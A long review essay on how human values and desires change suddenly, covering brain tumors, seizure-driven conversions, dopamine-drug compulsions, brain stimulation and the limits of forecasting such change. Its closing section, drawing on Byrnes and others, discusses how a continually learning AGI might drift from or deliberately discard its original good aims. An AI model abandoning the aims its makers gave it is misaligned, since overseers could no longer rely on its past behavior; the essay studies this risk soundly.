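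A brain-imaging study is sometimes taken to support the idea of a more specific change. In *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders*, Scarpazza, Finos and colleagues (2021) used lesion network mapping on 19 cases. The lesions were in many places, including the frontal lobes, the hippocampus and the hypothalamus, but 18 of the 19 fell on one network, whose main parts were the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides and regions along the midline at the back of the brain.

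The shared network doesn't contradict Joyal. All 19 patients had a wider loss of impulse control, so the network might produce disinhibition in general. To show that it does something more specific, the researchers would have needed to compare these lesions with those of disinhibited patients who showed no interest in children, but they did not. Their maps were also approximate, because they had the original scans for only two patients and traced several lesions from written descriptions. They used one standard map of the disease for four patients with frontotemporal dementia, so those four maps were identical.

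Scarpazza and colleagues propose that the behavior requires impairments in both controlling impulses and understanding people and social rules. They think this makes it less likely that a hidden interest was released. But moral judgment was impaired in only nine of their patients. There was no information on six, and it was intact in the other four, including the Virginia schoolteacher. These four men are evidence against the theory unless they had some other difficulty in understanding people.

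Scarpazza, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Acquired Pedophilia*, tried to settle some of these questions by polling 52 experts. Thirteen were researchers who had published such cases, and the rest were editors of scientific journals. A statement passed if at least 75 percent of each group supported it, and 63 did. The panel agreed that the acquired and developmental forms are distinct, that the acquired form begins in people with no earlier interest in children, and that a patient may lose impulse control while still knowing that his acts are wrong.

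This agreement is useful to doctors, who may otherwise miss a treatable tumor, but it is weaker evidence about where the desire comes from. If experts define the acquired form as beginning without any earlier interest, a man who had such an interest does not count as a case. The panel called the question of hidden earlier interests scientifically interesting but not legally important.

### Conversion after a seizure

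Doctors had already recorded some possible examples when William James speculated that something like epilepsy might cause a few sudden conversions. *Sudden Religious Conversions in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* (Dewhurst and Beard, 1970) retells a case from the early 1870s in which a man believed after a fit that he was in Heaven. He said his body took three days to rejoin his soul. He was sure that God had sent the experience to convert him and that he would have no more fits.

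Dewhurst and Beard also described six patients of their own. One was a bus conductor, whose story Oliver Sacks later retold and the blog Neurowhoa quotes. He was collecting fares when he was overcome with bliss and felt that he was literally in Heaven. He kept collecting them correctly while telling his passengers how happy he was to be there. He heard divine voices for two days and still believed in the experience afterward. Three years later he had seizures on three successive days, became elated again and said his mind had cleared. He no longer believed in Heaven, Hell, an afterlife or the divinity of Christ.

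Each episode seems to have overturned whatever he believed at the time and left him certain of the opposite. If seizures implanted religious belief, the second episode should have strengthened his faith. In the network models of belief, a seizure might act as a large random push that moves a person from one stable outlook to another. One case isn't enough to establish this, and the account doesn't rule out private doubts that had been building for months.

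Arzy and Schurr (2016), in *God has sent me to you*, recorded the brain activity of a 45-year-old factory worker as such an episode began. He was an Orthodox Jew who kept the rituals without deep religious feeling. Doctors in Jerusalem had reduced his epilepsy medication to observe his seizures. Eight hours after a seizure, he stared at the ceiling for several minutes and began to pray. He then shouted to God, pulled off the electrodes and walked around the department looking for followers. He said God had ordered him to redeem the people of Israel, but he had no concrete plan and expected God to supply one.

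Arzy and Schurr compared the recording from the first minutes of the episode, while he was still lying down, with one made earlier. One pattern of fast electrical activity, at 30 to 40 cycles per second, lasted 180 milliseconds on average in each one-second sample, up from 3 milliseconds in the earlier recording. They traced it to the left prefrontal cortex, although his seizures started in the right temporal lobe. Twelve healthy people showed no such change between two recordings.

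The recording suggests that the episode wasn't simply a continuation of the seizure, but it doesn't show that the prefrontal activity caused the man's belief. Excitement might produce a similar pattern, and tense muscles in the face and scalp can too. The term "conversion" also fits the episode only loosely, because the man already belonged to the religion, doctors diagnosed a type of psychosis that can follow seizures, and his sense of mission disappeared within hours of treatment with an antipsychotic drug.

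Religious conversions in epilepsy are rare. Aaen-Stockdale (2012), in *Neuroscience for the soul*, points out that Dewhurst and Beard themselves called them uncommon and cited 17 other studies that reported none. The available percentages are for religious experiences of any kind, most of which presumably don't lead to conversion.

| Group | Share with religious experiences | Source |
|---|---|---|
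| Epilepsy patients in large studies | 1 to 2.3% | Aaen-Stockdale |
| Partial epilepsy, during a seizure | 0.4 to 3.1% | *Spirituality and religion in epilepsy* (2008) |
| All epilepsy, after a seizure | 1.3% | *Exploring the Neural Pathways of Faith* |
| Temporal lobe epilepsy, after a seizure | 2.2% | *Exploring the Neural Pathways of Faith* |

Between 20 and 60 percent of the general population report religious experiences, far more than in the epilepsy studies. Aaen-Stockdale finds this curious, but the two figures probably measure different things. A survey of the public counts a moment of awe in a cathedral 30 years ago, while a neurologist may record only what happens around a seizure. Neurologists also find more religious experiences when they ask about them systematically.

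A patient's surroundings seem to influence what the experience means to them. In a Japanese study of 137 people with temporal lobe epilepsy, three had religious experiences. All three had also been psychotic, and each had a mother or mother-in-law who strongly influenced their religious life. One of them joined a folk religion that worshiped a god of water and later converted three more times. Perhaps the illness produced an overwhelming feeling and the family supplied an explanation for it.

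Collicutt (2022), in *Religion, Brains, and Persons*, interviewed people with epilepsy and found that knowing the medical cause of these experiences did not seem to make the experiences less meaningful to them. According to The Conversation's *Oliver Sacks, the brain and God*, the novelist Fyodor Dostoyevsky said he wouldn't exchange the feeling he had before his seizures for all the joys of life.

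Brain injury can also remove religious feeling. Collicutt describes Mary, a magistrate and active Christian who spent three weeks in a coma after a road accident. When she woke up, her sense of God's presence had almost disappeared. She said she felt something like bereavement but hadn't lost her faith. For years she acted as if the feeling were still there and hoped it would come back, which it partly did. Mary seems to have kept a value after losing much of the feeling that went with it, whereas the schoolteacher had a desire that conflicted with his values.

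### Gambling on a Parkinson's drug

Four of the men in Joyal's review had Parkinson's disease and were taking dopamine agonists. The expert panel narrowly accepted that these drugs can lead to acquired pedophilia, with 77 percent of the researchers and 78 percent of the editors in favor. Other compulsions are much more common in people who take these drugs, and researchers have studied those compulsions in thousands of patients.

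Parkinson's disease kills midbrain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal each other. People with too little dopamine move slowly and stiffly. Doctors can prescribe levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or a dopamine agonist, which acts directly on dopamine receptors. In 2005, Dodd and colleagues described 11 patients who had become pathological gamblers while taking an agonist. Seven of them began gambling within three months of starting the drug or increasing the dose.

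In 2010, Weintraub and colleagues reported on 3,090 patients at clinics in the United States and Canada. They looked for compulsive gambling, buying and sexual behavior, and for binge eating.

| Patients | At least one compulsion |
|---|---|
| Taking a dopamine agonist | 17.1% |
| Not taking one | 6.9% |

If the agonists account for the whole difference, they caused about 60 percent of the compulsions among the people taking them. But doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who may be more impulsive anyway. The comparison could also understate the effect of dopamine drugs in general, because most patients in the second row were taking levodopa, which was linked to compulsions too.

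Parkinson's disease alone doesn't seem to cause these problems. In 2013, Weintraub and colleagues compared newly diagnosed patients who had not yet taken any dopamine drug with healthy people. About a fifth of each group reported some symptom of poor impulse control. The questionnaire counted mild symptoms, so this figure can't be compared with the 6.9 percent. People without Parkinson's who take agonists for restless legs can develop the same compulsions.

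A French study by Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 patients. Within five years, an estimated 52 percent of those who had ever taken an agonist developed a compulsive behavior, compared with 12 percent of those who never had. Among 30 patients with such behavior who stopped taking the drug, about half no longer had the behavior a year later. This suggests that the drug was sustaining many of the compulsions. However, a patient whose gambling is discovered may also lose access to the family bank account, which would help him stop regardless of any change in his brain.

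### How a drug could teach someone to gamble

The usual explanation uses the rule for the pull of choir night, in which each reward *r* moves the pull *V* by a fraction α of the gap between them. Researchers call this gap, *r* − *V*, the prediction error, because *V* is also a forecast of the reward. Dopamine cells behave roughly as if they were signaling this error, firing more than usual when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse. An agonist keeps stimulating dopamine receptors even when the cells fire less, so a person taking one may still learn from wins but barely learn from losses.

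In 2004, Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly tested this idea with patients who learned by trial and error which of two symbols was more often correct. Patients who had taken their dopamine medication were better at choosing the symbols that usually won, while those who hadn't were better at avoiding the symbols that usually lost. The study didn't examine gambling addiction, but its results support the assumption that medication changes the balance between learning from wins and learning from losses.

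A slot machine shows why this matters. Suppose each bet has a one-in-four chance of winning 2 euros and otherwise loses 1 euro. The average result is a loss of 25 cents. With equal learning from wins and losses, the machine's pull settles around −0.25, and a man who learns this way will lose interest. Now suppose a drug reduces the learning rate for losses to a quarter of the rate for wins. The pull settles where the average upward and downward changes cancel out:

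0.25 × (2 − *V*) = 0.75 × 0.25 × (*V* + 1),

which gives *V* = 0.71. The machine now attracts him, although he loses as much money as before and could tell anyone who asked that the odds are bad.

If he stops taking the drug and keeps playing, he will learn normally from his losses again. With α at 0.1, the pull will fall below zero after about 13 bets on average. But if he avoids the machine, the pull doesn't change under this simple rule, and he might feel it again as soon as he walks into a casino. The model therefore predicts that compulsions should often outlast the drug, which fits the slow recovery in the French study.

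Dopamine may also make a familiar reward more tempting at the moment of choice, without any new learning. A compulsion caused only by this effect should end soon after the drug leaves the body. Both effects could occur in the same patient, and daily records from the weeks after withdrawal would help separate them.

Neither account explains why one man gambles and another shops, or why most people on the drugs do neither. The person's earlier traits probably explain part of the difference. Weintraub and colleagues found compulsions more often in people with a family history of gambling problems. Dose may matter too, because the disease usually damages the part of the striatum that controls movement before the part more concerned with reward. A dose that restores movement may therefore overstimulate the reward circuits. As with the tumor, the treatment could be amplifying an inclination that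 had been too weak to cause trouble.

### The man who came to love Johnny Cash

Deep brain stimulation can change what a person likes while the stimulation is switched on. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered device that sends electrical pulses. They use this treatment mostly for Parkinson's disease and occasionally for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder.

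In 2014, Mantione, Figee and Denys described a 59-year-old patient, Mr. B., who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. He had never been a great music lover, but he listened to Dutch songs, the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. Doctors stimulated his nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward, and his anxiety and obsessions improved. About half a year later, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought Cash's recordings and stopped listening to anything else. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he lost interest in Cash and went back to his old favorites.

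The stimulation can't have contained any information about Johnny Cash. It seems to have made Mr. B. respond strongly to music he happened to hear, and the taste then depended on both his memory of that music and the current. His recovery from the disorder might have let him enjoy music more in general, but it wouldn't explain why he went back to the Rolling Stones whenever the device stopped. The evidence is one man's account of his listening habits. Turning the device on and off without telling him would have been a better test, because he may have known when the batteries were low.

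Mr. B. welcomed the changes and spoke of himself as a new and improved version. Another Dutch case shows how hard it can be to interpret such approval. In 2004, Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man whose stimulation for Parkinson's disease had made him manic. He ran up debts and no longer recognized that anything was wrong. With the device off, he could judge his situation clearly but was bedridden. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. He accepted the mania so that he could move, not because he wanted to be manic.

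### How often stimulation changes personality

Cases like these have led many ethicists to worry that brain stimulation turns patients into different people. In 2018, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found very few original studies behind the claim. They concluded that ethicists had mostly been citing one another and a handful of striking cases, and they called the result a bubble.

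A lack of studies doesn't mean such changes are rare. Lewis and colleagues interviewed patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers in 2015. Six of 27 patients thought brain stimulation had changed their personality, and 10 of 23 caregivers thought it had changed the patient's. The caregivers may have noticed changes that the patients couldn't see, or they may have been adjusting to a partner who no longer needed so much help.

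Even accurate reports of change don't show that the current caused it. Patients with Parkinson's disease usually take less dopamine medication after the operation, which can end a gambling compulsion or leave a person apathetic, and their disease continues to progress. The expert panel on acquired pedophilia rejected a statement that stimulation may increase the risk of such behavior by affecting sexual drive or self-control. Sixty-nine percent of the researchers agreed with the statement, but only 44 percent of the editors did.

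### Onset, reversal and endorsement

| Person or group | Onset | After the cause stopped | The person's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolteacher with a tumor | While the tumor was growing; exact timing unknown | Urges subsided after each operation | Knew it was wrong |
| Bus conductor with epilepsy | Sudden | Kept his faith for three years, then lost it after more seizures | Believed in each new outlook |
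| Factory worker with epilepsy | Eight hours after a seizure | Mission vanished within hours of treatment | Believed in it at the time |
| Patients on dopamine agonists | Often within three months | About half recovered within a year | Varied |
| Mr. B. | About six months into stimulation | Interest vanished when the batteries ran down | Welcomed it |

The bus conductor comes closest to a lasting change of values, because his new faith continued long after the seizure and he endorsed it. But the account describes only his beliefs, so we don't know whether he became more generous or cared more about tradition.

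His case also shows that a desire or belief can have a physical cause and still outlast it. The seizure may have been needed only to start the change, which memory and conviction then sustained. In the cusp model, this persistence is called hysteresis. Even if the schoolteacher's urges had continued after surgeons removed his tumor, the tumor might still have caused them. If a desire goes away when a suspected cause is removed, that is therefore good evidence that the cause was maintaining it, but a desire that persists tells us little about how it began.

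The published cases probably make reversal look more common than it is. A doctor who removes a tumor and sees a disturbing behavior disappear has an interesting report to write. If the behavior continues, she may conclude that the tumor was a coincidence and never publish the case.

Having a new desire is different from endorsing it. A patient who hates his urge to gamble has a desire that conflicts with his values, even if he acts on it every night. A patient who thinks gambling has made his life better may have changed more deeply, or may have lost the ability to judge the damage. Asking him again after he stops taking the drug would show whether he still approves, but his brain would then be in a different state, so neither answer is automatically the true one.

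### Which subsystem changed

We can use Byrnes's model to sort these causes by where they act in the brain. This sorting is an inference from how he divides the brain, and none of the case reports tested it.

The schoolteacher's tumor pressed on the cortex, which belongs to the Learning Subsystem. It may have disrupted learned predictions of harm and disgrace that would normally have made the idea of acting on an urge unappealing. The tumor may therefore have weakened inhibition without creating a new drive, since the urge itself could have come from innate sexual drives in the Steering Subsystem that the tumor never touched.

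Seizures in the temporal lobe also start in the Learning Subsystem. They might activate a thought and a feeling of overwhelming importance together, and the person would then learn from the experience as if something momentous had really happened. That could explain why the bus conductor's belief lasted. The factory worker's delusion may have disappeared too quickly for him to learn much from it, or the drug may have restored his ability to doubt it.

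Dopamine agonists act on the connection between the two subsystems. The cells that release dopamine are in the midbrain, part of the Steering Subsystem, while many of the receptors are in the striatum, part of the Learning Subsystem. In effect, the drug falsifies the signal that the first uses to train the second. The gambler can therefore learn to want something his innate drives would not normally have taught him to want, even if those drives stay the same. Mr. B.'s electrode was also in the striatum, but his taste disappeared with the current, so the stimulation probably changed how strongly a learned thought attracted him more than it changed what he had learned.

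The best candidates for a changed drive are patients with damage to the hypothalamus, where Byrnes places much of the Steering Subsystem. Joyal's review includes a 50-year-old man with a tumor there who began making sexual advances to children. He also lost his financial judgment and went bankrupt, which a change to an innate drive alone should not cause, and Scarpazza and colleagues list the thalamus and brainstem among the damaged areas. So even in his case, we can't tell whether a new drive or a loss of control caused his behavior.

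## How far value change in an individual can be predicted

A neurologist who finds a tumor in a man's frontal lobes can warn his family that he may change, but she can't tell them whether he will gamble, shout at his children or sit on the sofa all day, or in which month the change will start.

A forecast about one person may correctly predict some aspects of a value change but not others, including whether it will happen, when, in which direction and by how much. For example, if a trainee priest who has begun to doubt loses his faith, he will probably come to care less about tradition. The gap between Belgians who still believe and those who no longer do, 1.3 points on a six-point scale, gives a rough idea of how much less. But neither fact helps much in predicting whether or when he will lose his faith.

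How important a value is to someone now may help a little in predicting whether it will change. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* found that the values people consider highly important are much more stable than those they consider less important, whereas strong and weak traits are about equally stable. The difference may arise partly because people answer more consistently about things that matter to them.

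It is much easier to predict how many people in a group will change than which ones. Barker found that 4 percent of workshop guests were full-time members of the Unification Church two years later. If the workshops and the guests stay the same, about 40 of the next 1,000 guests will become long-term members, and the number will usually fall between 28 and 52. A forecaster could predict this number correctly without being able to name any of the 40. Similarly, Hui and colleagues could not pick out future converts by their traits or values. Psychiatrists have the same problem. According to *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder*, risk factors found in groups are little help in predicting which patient will relapse and when.

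### Rare outcomes and false alarms

Suppose 1 person in 10,000 will turn violent for a cause. The police have a test that flags 90 percent of these people and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. If they test a million people, they will flag 90 of the 100 who will turn violent, along with 49,995 of the 999,900 who won't. Only about 1 in 560 of the people they flag will turn violent.

The same test is more useful in a group where violence is more common. The second row of the table assumes that everyone who turns violent comes from the 8 percent of people who would sometimes justify violence.

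| Group | Share who will turn violent | Share of flagged people who will |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 560 |
| People who say violence is sometimes justified | 1 in 800 | 1 in 45 |
| People already convicted of violent extremism | 3 in 100 | More than 1 in 3 |

For half of the flagged members of the public to be real cases, the test could wrongly flag only about 1 person in 11,000.

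Nobody knows whether any real test comes close to the imaginary one. Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, reviewed 20 studies of six tools, most of them lists of risk factors that guide a professional's judgment. None of the studies assessed people first and then waited to see who became violent. The reviewers also looked at some newer papers and found no such study there either. (They are the source of the 3 percent in the table.)

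The most studied tool is the TRAP-18, a list of 18 warning signs. In four studies that compared violent extremists with nonviolent ones, its scores had a pooled correlation of 0.62 with violence. This is suspiciously high, since the figure for a widely used tool for predicting sexual reoffending is about 0.38. Researchers who already know who carried out an attack may find more warning signs in that person's file. The studies were also small, and their correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.82. The highest figure comes from a sample of 44 people, only two of whom had been violent. The tool's lead developer wrote or co-wrote most of the research on it and may earn royalties from its sales.

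Even at face value, these results are much less accurate than the imaginary test. In a study of 80 Islamist offenders in Germany, a randomly chosen attacker scored higher than a randomly chosen non-attacker 88 percent of the time. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 5 percent of non-attackers would catch only about half of attackers. The review found no direct evidence on how often the tools wrongly flag people in practice.

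Practitioners may also apply the tools less consistently than researchers do. When two researchers scored 50 cases with one tool, the ERG22+, their agreement was 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When 33 trained practitioners scored two cases, their agreement was only 0.47 and 0.59. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues still think the tools are worth using as checklists, because structured assessments have long outperformed unaided judgment in criminology. But the tools are meant to predict violence, and people can turn violent without their values changing.

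### How often identical twins differ

Identical twins have the same genes and usually grow up in the same home, so differences between them show how much a forecaster would miss even with full knowledge of a person's genes and home. Researchers also compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people, to separate the effects of genes and home.

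Discover's *Heritability of religiosity* describes a study of 169 identical and 104 fraternal pairs of adult male twins, whose average age was 33. Religiousness correlated at 0.62 between identical twins and 0.42 between fraternal twins. The researchers attributed 44 percent of the variation to genes and 18 percent to the shared environment. The remaining 38 percent comes from experiences that only one twin had, chance and measurement error. Someone who knew everything about a man's genes and childhood home would therefore still misjudge his religiousness by about 0.6 standard deviations (√0.38), compared with 1 for someone who knew neither.

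The men also recalled how religious they had been as adolescents. The shared environment accounted for 56 percent of the variation in their answers and genes for only 12 percent. A religious upbringing therefore seems to predict a teenager's faith better than a grown man's, though both twins may have been remembering the same household rather than their own beliefs.

These proportions vary between societies. *Familial Resemblance in Religiousness in a Secular Society* surveyed 2,237 Danish twins and found that answers to most questions correlated highly within both identical and fraternal pairs, which suggests that shared surroundings have a large influence.

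*Do Genetic Factors Influence Religious Life* (Bradshaw and Ellison, 2008), an American study, is the closest thing to a twin study of conversion. It analyzed several aspects of religion, including transformations and commitments, and found both genetic and environmental influences. One question was whether participants had been "born again", meaning that they had committed themselves to Jesus at a turning point in their lives. Patheos' *Religious fundamentalism is in the genes* (2009) reports that genes accounted for 65 percent of the variation in the answers, and concludes that such people are born that way rather than raised to be, and can't help it.

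Even if genes account for 65 percent of the variation in whether people say they have been born again, identical twins can still give different answers. Researchers often treat a yes-or-no answer as the result of an underlying tendency that follows a bell curve. If this tendency correlates at 0.65 between identical twins and half the population answers yes, the twins will differ in a little over a quarter of pairs, compared with half of pairs of unrelated people. Fewer twin pairs will differ if a shared upbringing makes them more alike still. The figure doesn't help predict when a turning point will happen, because twins who both answer yes may have had theirs 20 years apart. The question may also partly measure who belongs to a church that expects its members to have a turning point.

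### Slower recovery before a jump

Genes and upbringing are fixed long before an adult changes, so they can at best identify who is at risk. To predict when someone will change, researchers need a sign that appears shortly beforehand. One candidate is critical slowing down, in which a system close to a sudden shift recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances.

In the cusp model, this happens because the churchgoer's opinion, after a small nudge away from its resting point *x*, returns at a rate of 3*x*² − *A*, which falls to zero at the point where his opinion jumps. In the table, *A* is 3 and one unit of model time is ten days.

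| Strength of the case for leaving | His usual opinion | Days for half of a disturbance to fade | Correlation between his answers five days apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.7 | 0.13 |
| 1.9 | −1.18 | 6 | 0.56 |
| 1.99 | −1.06 | 20 | 0.84 |

Long before a believer abruptly leaves his faith, a rumor about the pastor bothers him for a day or two. Shortly before he leaves, such a rumor bothers him for weeks, although his usual opinion still looks like a believer's. If he answered the same question every few days as the change approached, each answer would resemble the previous one more closely (rising autocorrelation), and the answers would vary more widely (rising variance). A researcher could detect both trends without knowing what was driving him away, which is why the method appeals to people studying subjects as different as lakes and depression.

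### Tests on mood

*Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology* (Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues, 2024) collects the studies that looked for these signals in individual patients. Participants rated their feelings on their phones up to ten times a day, often for months. The table shows results for rising autocorrelation. A signal counts as a hit if the person's symptoms then changed sharply, and as a false alarm if they did not.

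| Participants | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Young adults at risk of mental illness | 24–30% | 24–30% |
| Adults with bipolar disorder | 25–36% | 16–25% |
| Adults who had recovered from depression | 37–42% | 6–22% |
| Adults with depression | 44% | 27% |

Among the at-risk young adults, the signal appeared as often in those who stayed the same as in those who got worse, so it did not predict who would get worse. It did best among people who had recovered from depression. Smit, Helmich and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal*, followed 37 such people, apparently from the same group, as they came off antidepressants. Each answered 524 times on average. Those who relapsed showed more than three times as many signals as those who stayed well, which seems to partly support the theory. But signals, counting both autocorrelation and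 variance, preceded only 32.9 percent of relapses.

A simpler method that ignored slowing down worked better. In *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, Smit and Snippe (2023) used a similar design with 41 people and checked whether each person's average answer to "I feel restless" rose above that person's usual range. It did in 15 of the 22 who relapsed (68 percent) and in 5 of the 19 who didn't (26 percent). In ten of the 15, the rise came at least a month before the relapse. A doctor could therefore have known that a relapse was likely, but not in which week.

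Three-quarters of the people whose restlessness rose relapsed, but so did more than half of the whole group. In a group where only a tenth relapse, the same method's predictions of relapse would be right less than a quarter of the time.

Helmich and colleagues give several reasons why slowing down might not appear before a sudden change. The change may come from a single severe event, such as a death in the family. The cause may build up too quickly, as when a patient stops a drug overnight. Researchers may also be measuring the wrong feelings or measuring too rarely. Even in ecology, a review of 126 ecosystems found signals before only 13 percent of shifts. *Anticipating critical transitions in psychological systems using early warning signals* (Dablander, Pichler and colleagues, 2022) adds that the signals depend heavily on the details of the system and are very sensitive to noise.

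If this is right, many of the most dramatic changes in people would come without this kind of warning. A sudden shock, such as Paul's vision on the road to Damascus or the iron rod that went through Phineas Gage's skull, may strike a person who was stable the day before. Warning signs are more likely when a churchgoer leaves after years of mounting disappointment.

Researchers have also tried to use critical slowing down to predict the direction of a change. *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down* reports a success with one man, whose signals indicated worsening depression before he relapsed. Among 122 at-risk young adults, the method predicted the change correctly for only one in four or five, and it did better than chance in only one version of the analysis.

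### Attempts with opinions and values

Nobody seems to have published a test for slowing down in an individual's values. *Predicting the emergence of self-radicalisation through social media*, by Bradbury, Bossomaier and Kernott, proposed a similar test, a pilot project that would look for slowing down in what people write before they radicalize.

Marghetis, Changaran Kumarath and Schille-Hudson (2022) surveyed people about sudden transformations in areas such as morality, religion and politics (*Critical transitions in belief and identity*). These were surprisingly common, and the bigger ones went along with changes in people's friendships and in how well their beliefs fit together. Because participants were describing past transformations, the survey can't show that a researcher could have predicted them.

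There is some evidence of warning signs before opinion shifts in whole populations. *Critical Transitions in Public Opinion* (Chung, Chew and Lai, 2016) detected one lasting shift in American party support, in 1991, preceded by critical slowing down (slower recovery from small disturbances). In the simulation in *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (2026), opinions fragment well before the eventual majority view has many supporters. One historical case and one simulation are limited evidence, and neither helps identify which voters will switch.

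The method would be harder to apply to a person's values than to their mood. Mood rises and falls every day, so researchers have many small disturbances to time. A person's ranking of values such as benevolence and power probably changes so little from day to day that most of the variation in their answers would be noise.

### What the site of an injury reveals

With a sudden brain injury, doctors know when the cause occurred, so they mainly need to predict whether the patient will change and how.

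The site of a brain injury helps somewhat in predicting whether a person will have a personality disorder afterward. In *Forensic psychiatric analysis of organic personality disorders after craniocerebral injury in Shanghai*, a third of all the people studied had one. The rate was about half among those with frontal or temporal damage and about one in nine among those with neither, so ruling out damage to these areas is more useful for prediction than finding it.

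The site of a brain injury is less useful for predicting the kind of change. In *Personality change after traumatic brain injury*, all the impulsive and apathetic patients had frontal damage, but so did 8 of 11 irritable patients and 6 of 10 with mood changes. A doctor who knows only that the damage is frontal can't tell a family whether to expect impulsiveness or apathy.

Knowing the location of brain damage more precisely may improve prediction. McCormick and colleagues asked relatives of five patients with hippocampal damage how the patients had changed. The biggest changes were that the patients felt overwhelmed more easily and depended more on others. Patients with ventromedial damage, by contrast, tended to become more irritable and less emotional. But this is a difference between group averages, and the five patients with hippocampal damage varied a great deal.

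Reports that select people by their behavior can also make the site of a brain injury look more informative than it is. Eighteen of 19 lesions in people with acquired pedophilia fell on one brain network. To use this for prediction, a doctor would need to know what share of people with damage to that network ever behave this way. That share may be tiny, like the share of people with radical opinions who turn violent.

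### Missing information and extreme sensitivity

Some forecasts fail only because the forecaster lacks information that exists. Hoda Muthana's father didn't expect her to leave for Syria, but someone who had read her hidden Twitter account might have.

Other outcomes may depend on differences too small to measure. Suppose a woman sees equally good arguments for and against joining a movement and thinks about it constantly. In the cusp model, with *A* at 3 and the same ten-day unit of time, her neutral position is unstable and any slight leaning grows. A leaning of 0.01 takes about 16 days to reach 1, and a leaning of 0.001 takes about 24, so measuring her opinion ten times as precisely adds only about eight days of warning. To predict her choice three months ahead, a researcher would have to detect a leaning of about two trillionths, and a friend's chance remark the next day could shift her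 opinion by more than that.

Only people near a balance point are this sensitive. When the churchgoer is far from leaving, disturbances fade, so we can safely predict that he will still believe next week. When he is close to leaving, we can also predict the direction of change, because he is far more likely to leave than to become devout, and small events mostly affect the timing.

Sometimes the deciding cause of value change lies outside the person. Nobody could have predicted Phineas Gage's accident by examining him that morning. Leijen and colleagues cite three sources of adult value change that Schwartz has proposed: events in society such as wars and economic crises, the physical decline of old age, and life events such as marriage or retirement. A researcher who studied only the person would fail to predict most of the societal events and many of the life events.

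It isn't clear how much each of these problems contributes to the failures so far. The 38 percent of variation in religiousness that genes and a shared home don't explain could come from any of them, or from careless answers. One way to find out is to add information and see whether forecasts improve. Forecasts of depression did improve. Rising restlessness predicted about twice as many relapses as slowing down had, so some of the earlier misses came from measuring the wrong thing. For values, researchers have not yet followed enough people closely enough to learn where the improvement would stop.

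## What the human cases imply for a brain-like artificial learner

Engineers could monitor a machine much more closely than psychologists have monitored any person. They may need to, if Steven Byrnes is right that a brain-like AGI could start out with good aims and lose them as it learns.

He compares the problem to that of a newly sworn-in president who wants to serve her people for her whole term. She can give an honest accountant the passwords to all her bank accounts, with instructions to report anything suspicious, and she can meet regularly with a level-headed friend. These precautions guard against dangers she has thought of, but they don't determine what she will want in five years. Parfit's young Russian likewise could sign away his land in advance but had no way to ensure that he would remain a socialist.

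In the same way, an AGI might sincerely try to be ethical and helpful today, then spend six months reading books and having new ideas. Its makers could hope that it still had the same aims, but they couldn't be sure. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A brain-like AGI would keep learning for as long as it ran.
2. Such learning can change an agent's values.
3. In people, values sometimes change quickly and without anyone foreseeing it.
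4. So good behavior now doesn't guarantee good behavior later.

The first two premises are enough for the conclusion, because a guarantee fails as soon as change is possible. The third is more relevant to practical questions for engineers, such as how often to check the system and how much warning to expect. It also requires assuming that the machine would resemble people in the ways that matter.

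### Whether the machine would keep learning

Byrnes treats continual learning as part of what makes an AGI brain-like. Suppose a system has learned that people buy less of something when its price rises, and then reads many studies that find minimum wages don't cause unemployment. A brain-like system would work out a subtler view of economics and keep it, using the same algorithm whether it was in the laboratory or deployed. A typical language model, whose internal settings (weights) stay fixed in use, can hold the new idea only while the text that prompted it remains in its input.

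Engineers could switch learning off once the system behaved well. Byrnes expects one expensive training run to supply many copies, and for routine work it might not matter if the copies never improved. But a frozen copy would be like a person who couldn't retain anything new. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with only pens and paper can learn new mathematics, and a system that couldn't do this would be of little use for research.

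Companies are also trying to add continual learning to language models. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying the problem may be easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. According to *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), chatbots already adapt within a conversation and some store notes for later ones, but researchers are still studying systems that change their own weights in use.

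### Whether learning would change its values

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, writes in *Bounded Alignment* (2025) that new experience could dilute an AGI's "factory settings" for good behavior, or that the AGI could deliberately discard them, over a lifespan that might be much longer than a human's. The AI researcher Pei Wang, in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, considers such change inevitable but not necessarily bad. He points out that human nature grew out of animal nature and departed from it. For example, a machine that came to care about people its makers had ignored would have changed for the better.

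In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes illustrates the premise with a story about a designer called Ev, who builds the first humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them sensible drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food, and tests them in the Africa of the time. When she returns in 2025, the drives are the same, but people are taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, using birth control and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. Although Ev designed every drive, she couldn't have predicted what people would want.

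The story is a better guide to how a civilization changes than to how one learner does, since no individual changed that much. Byrnes also thinks people's most cherished values still come from their social instincts and center on other people. So a designer who chooses a learner's drives well might get its broad concerns right and be surprised mainly by the details, though these can still be harmful.

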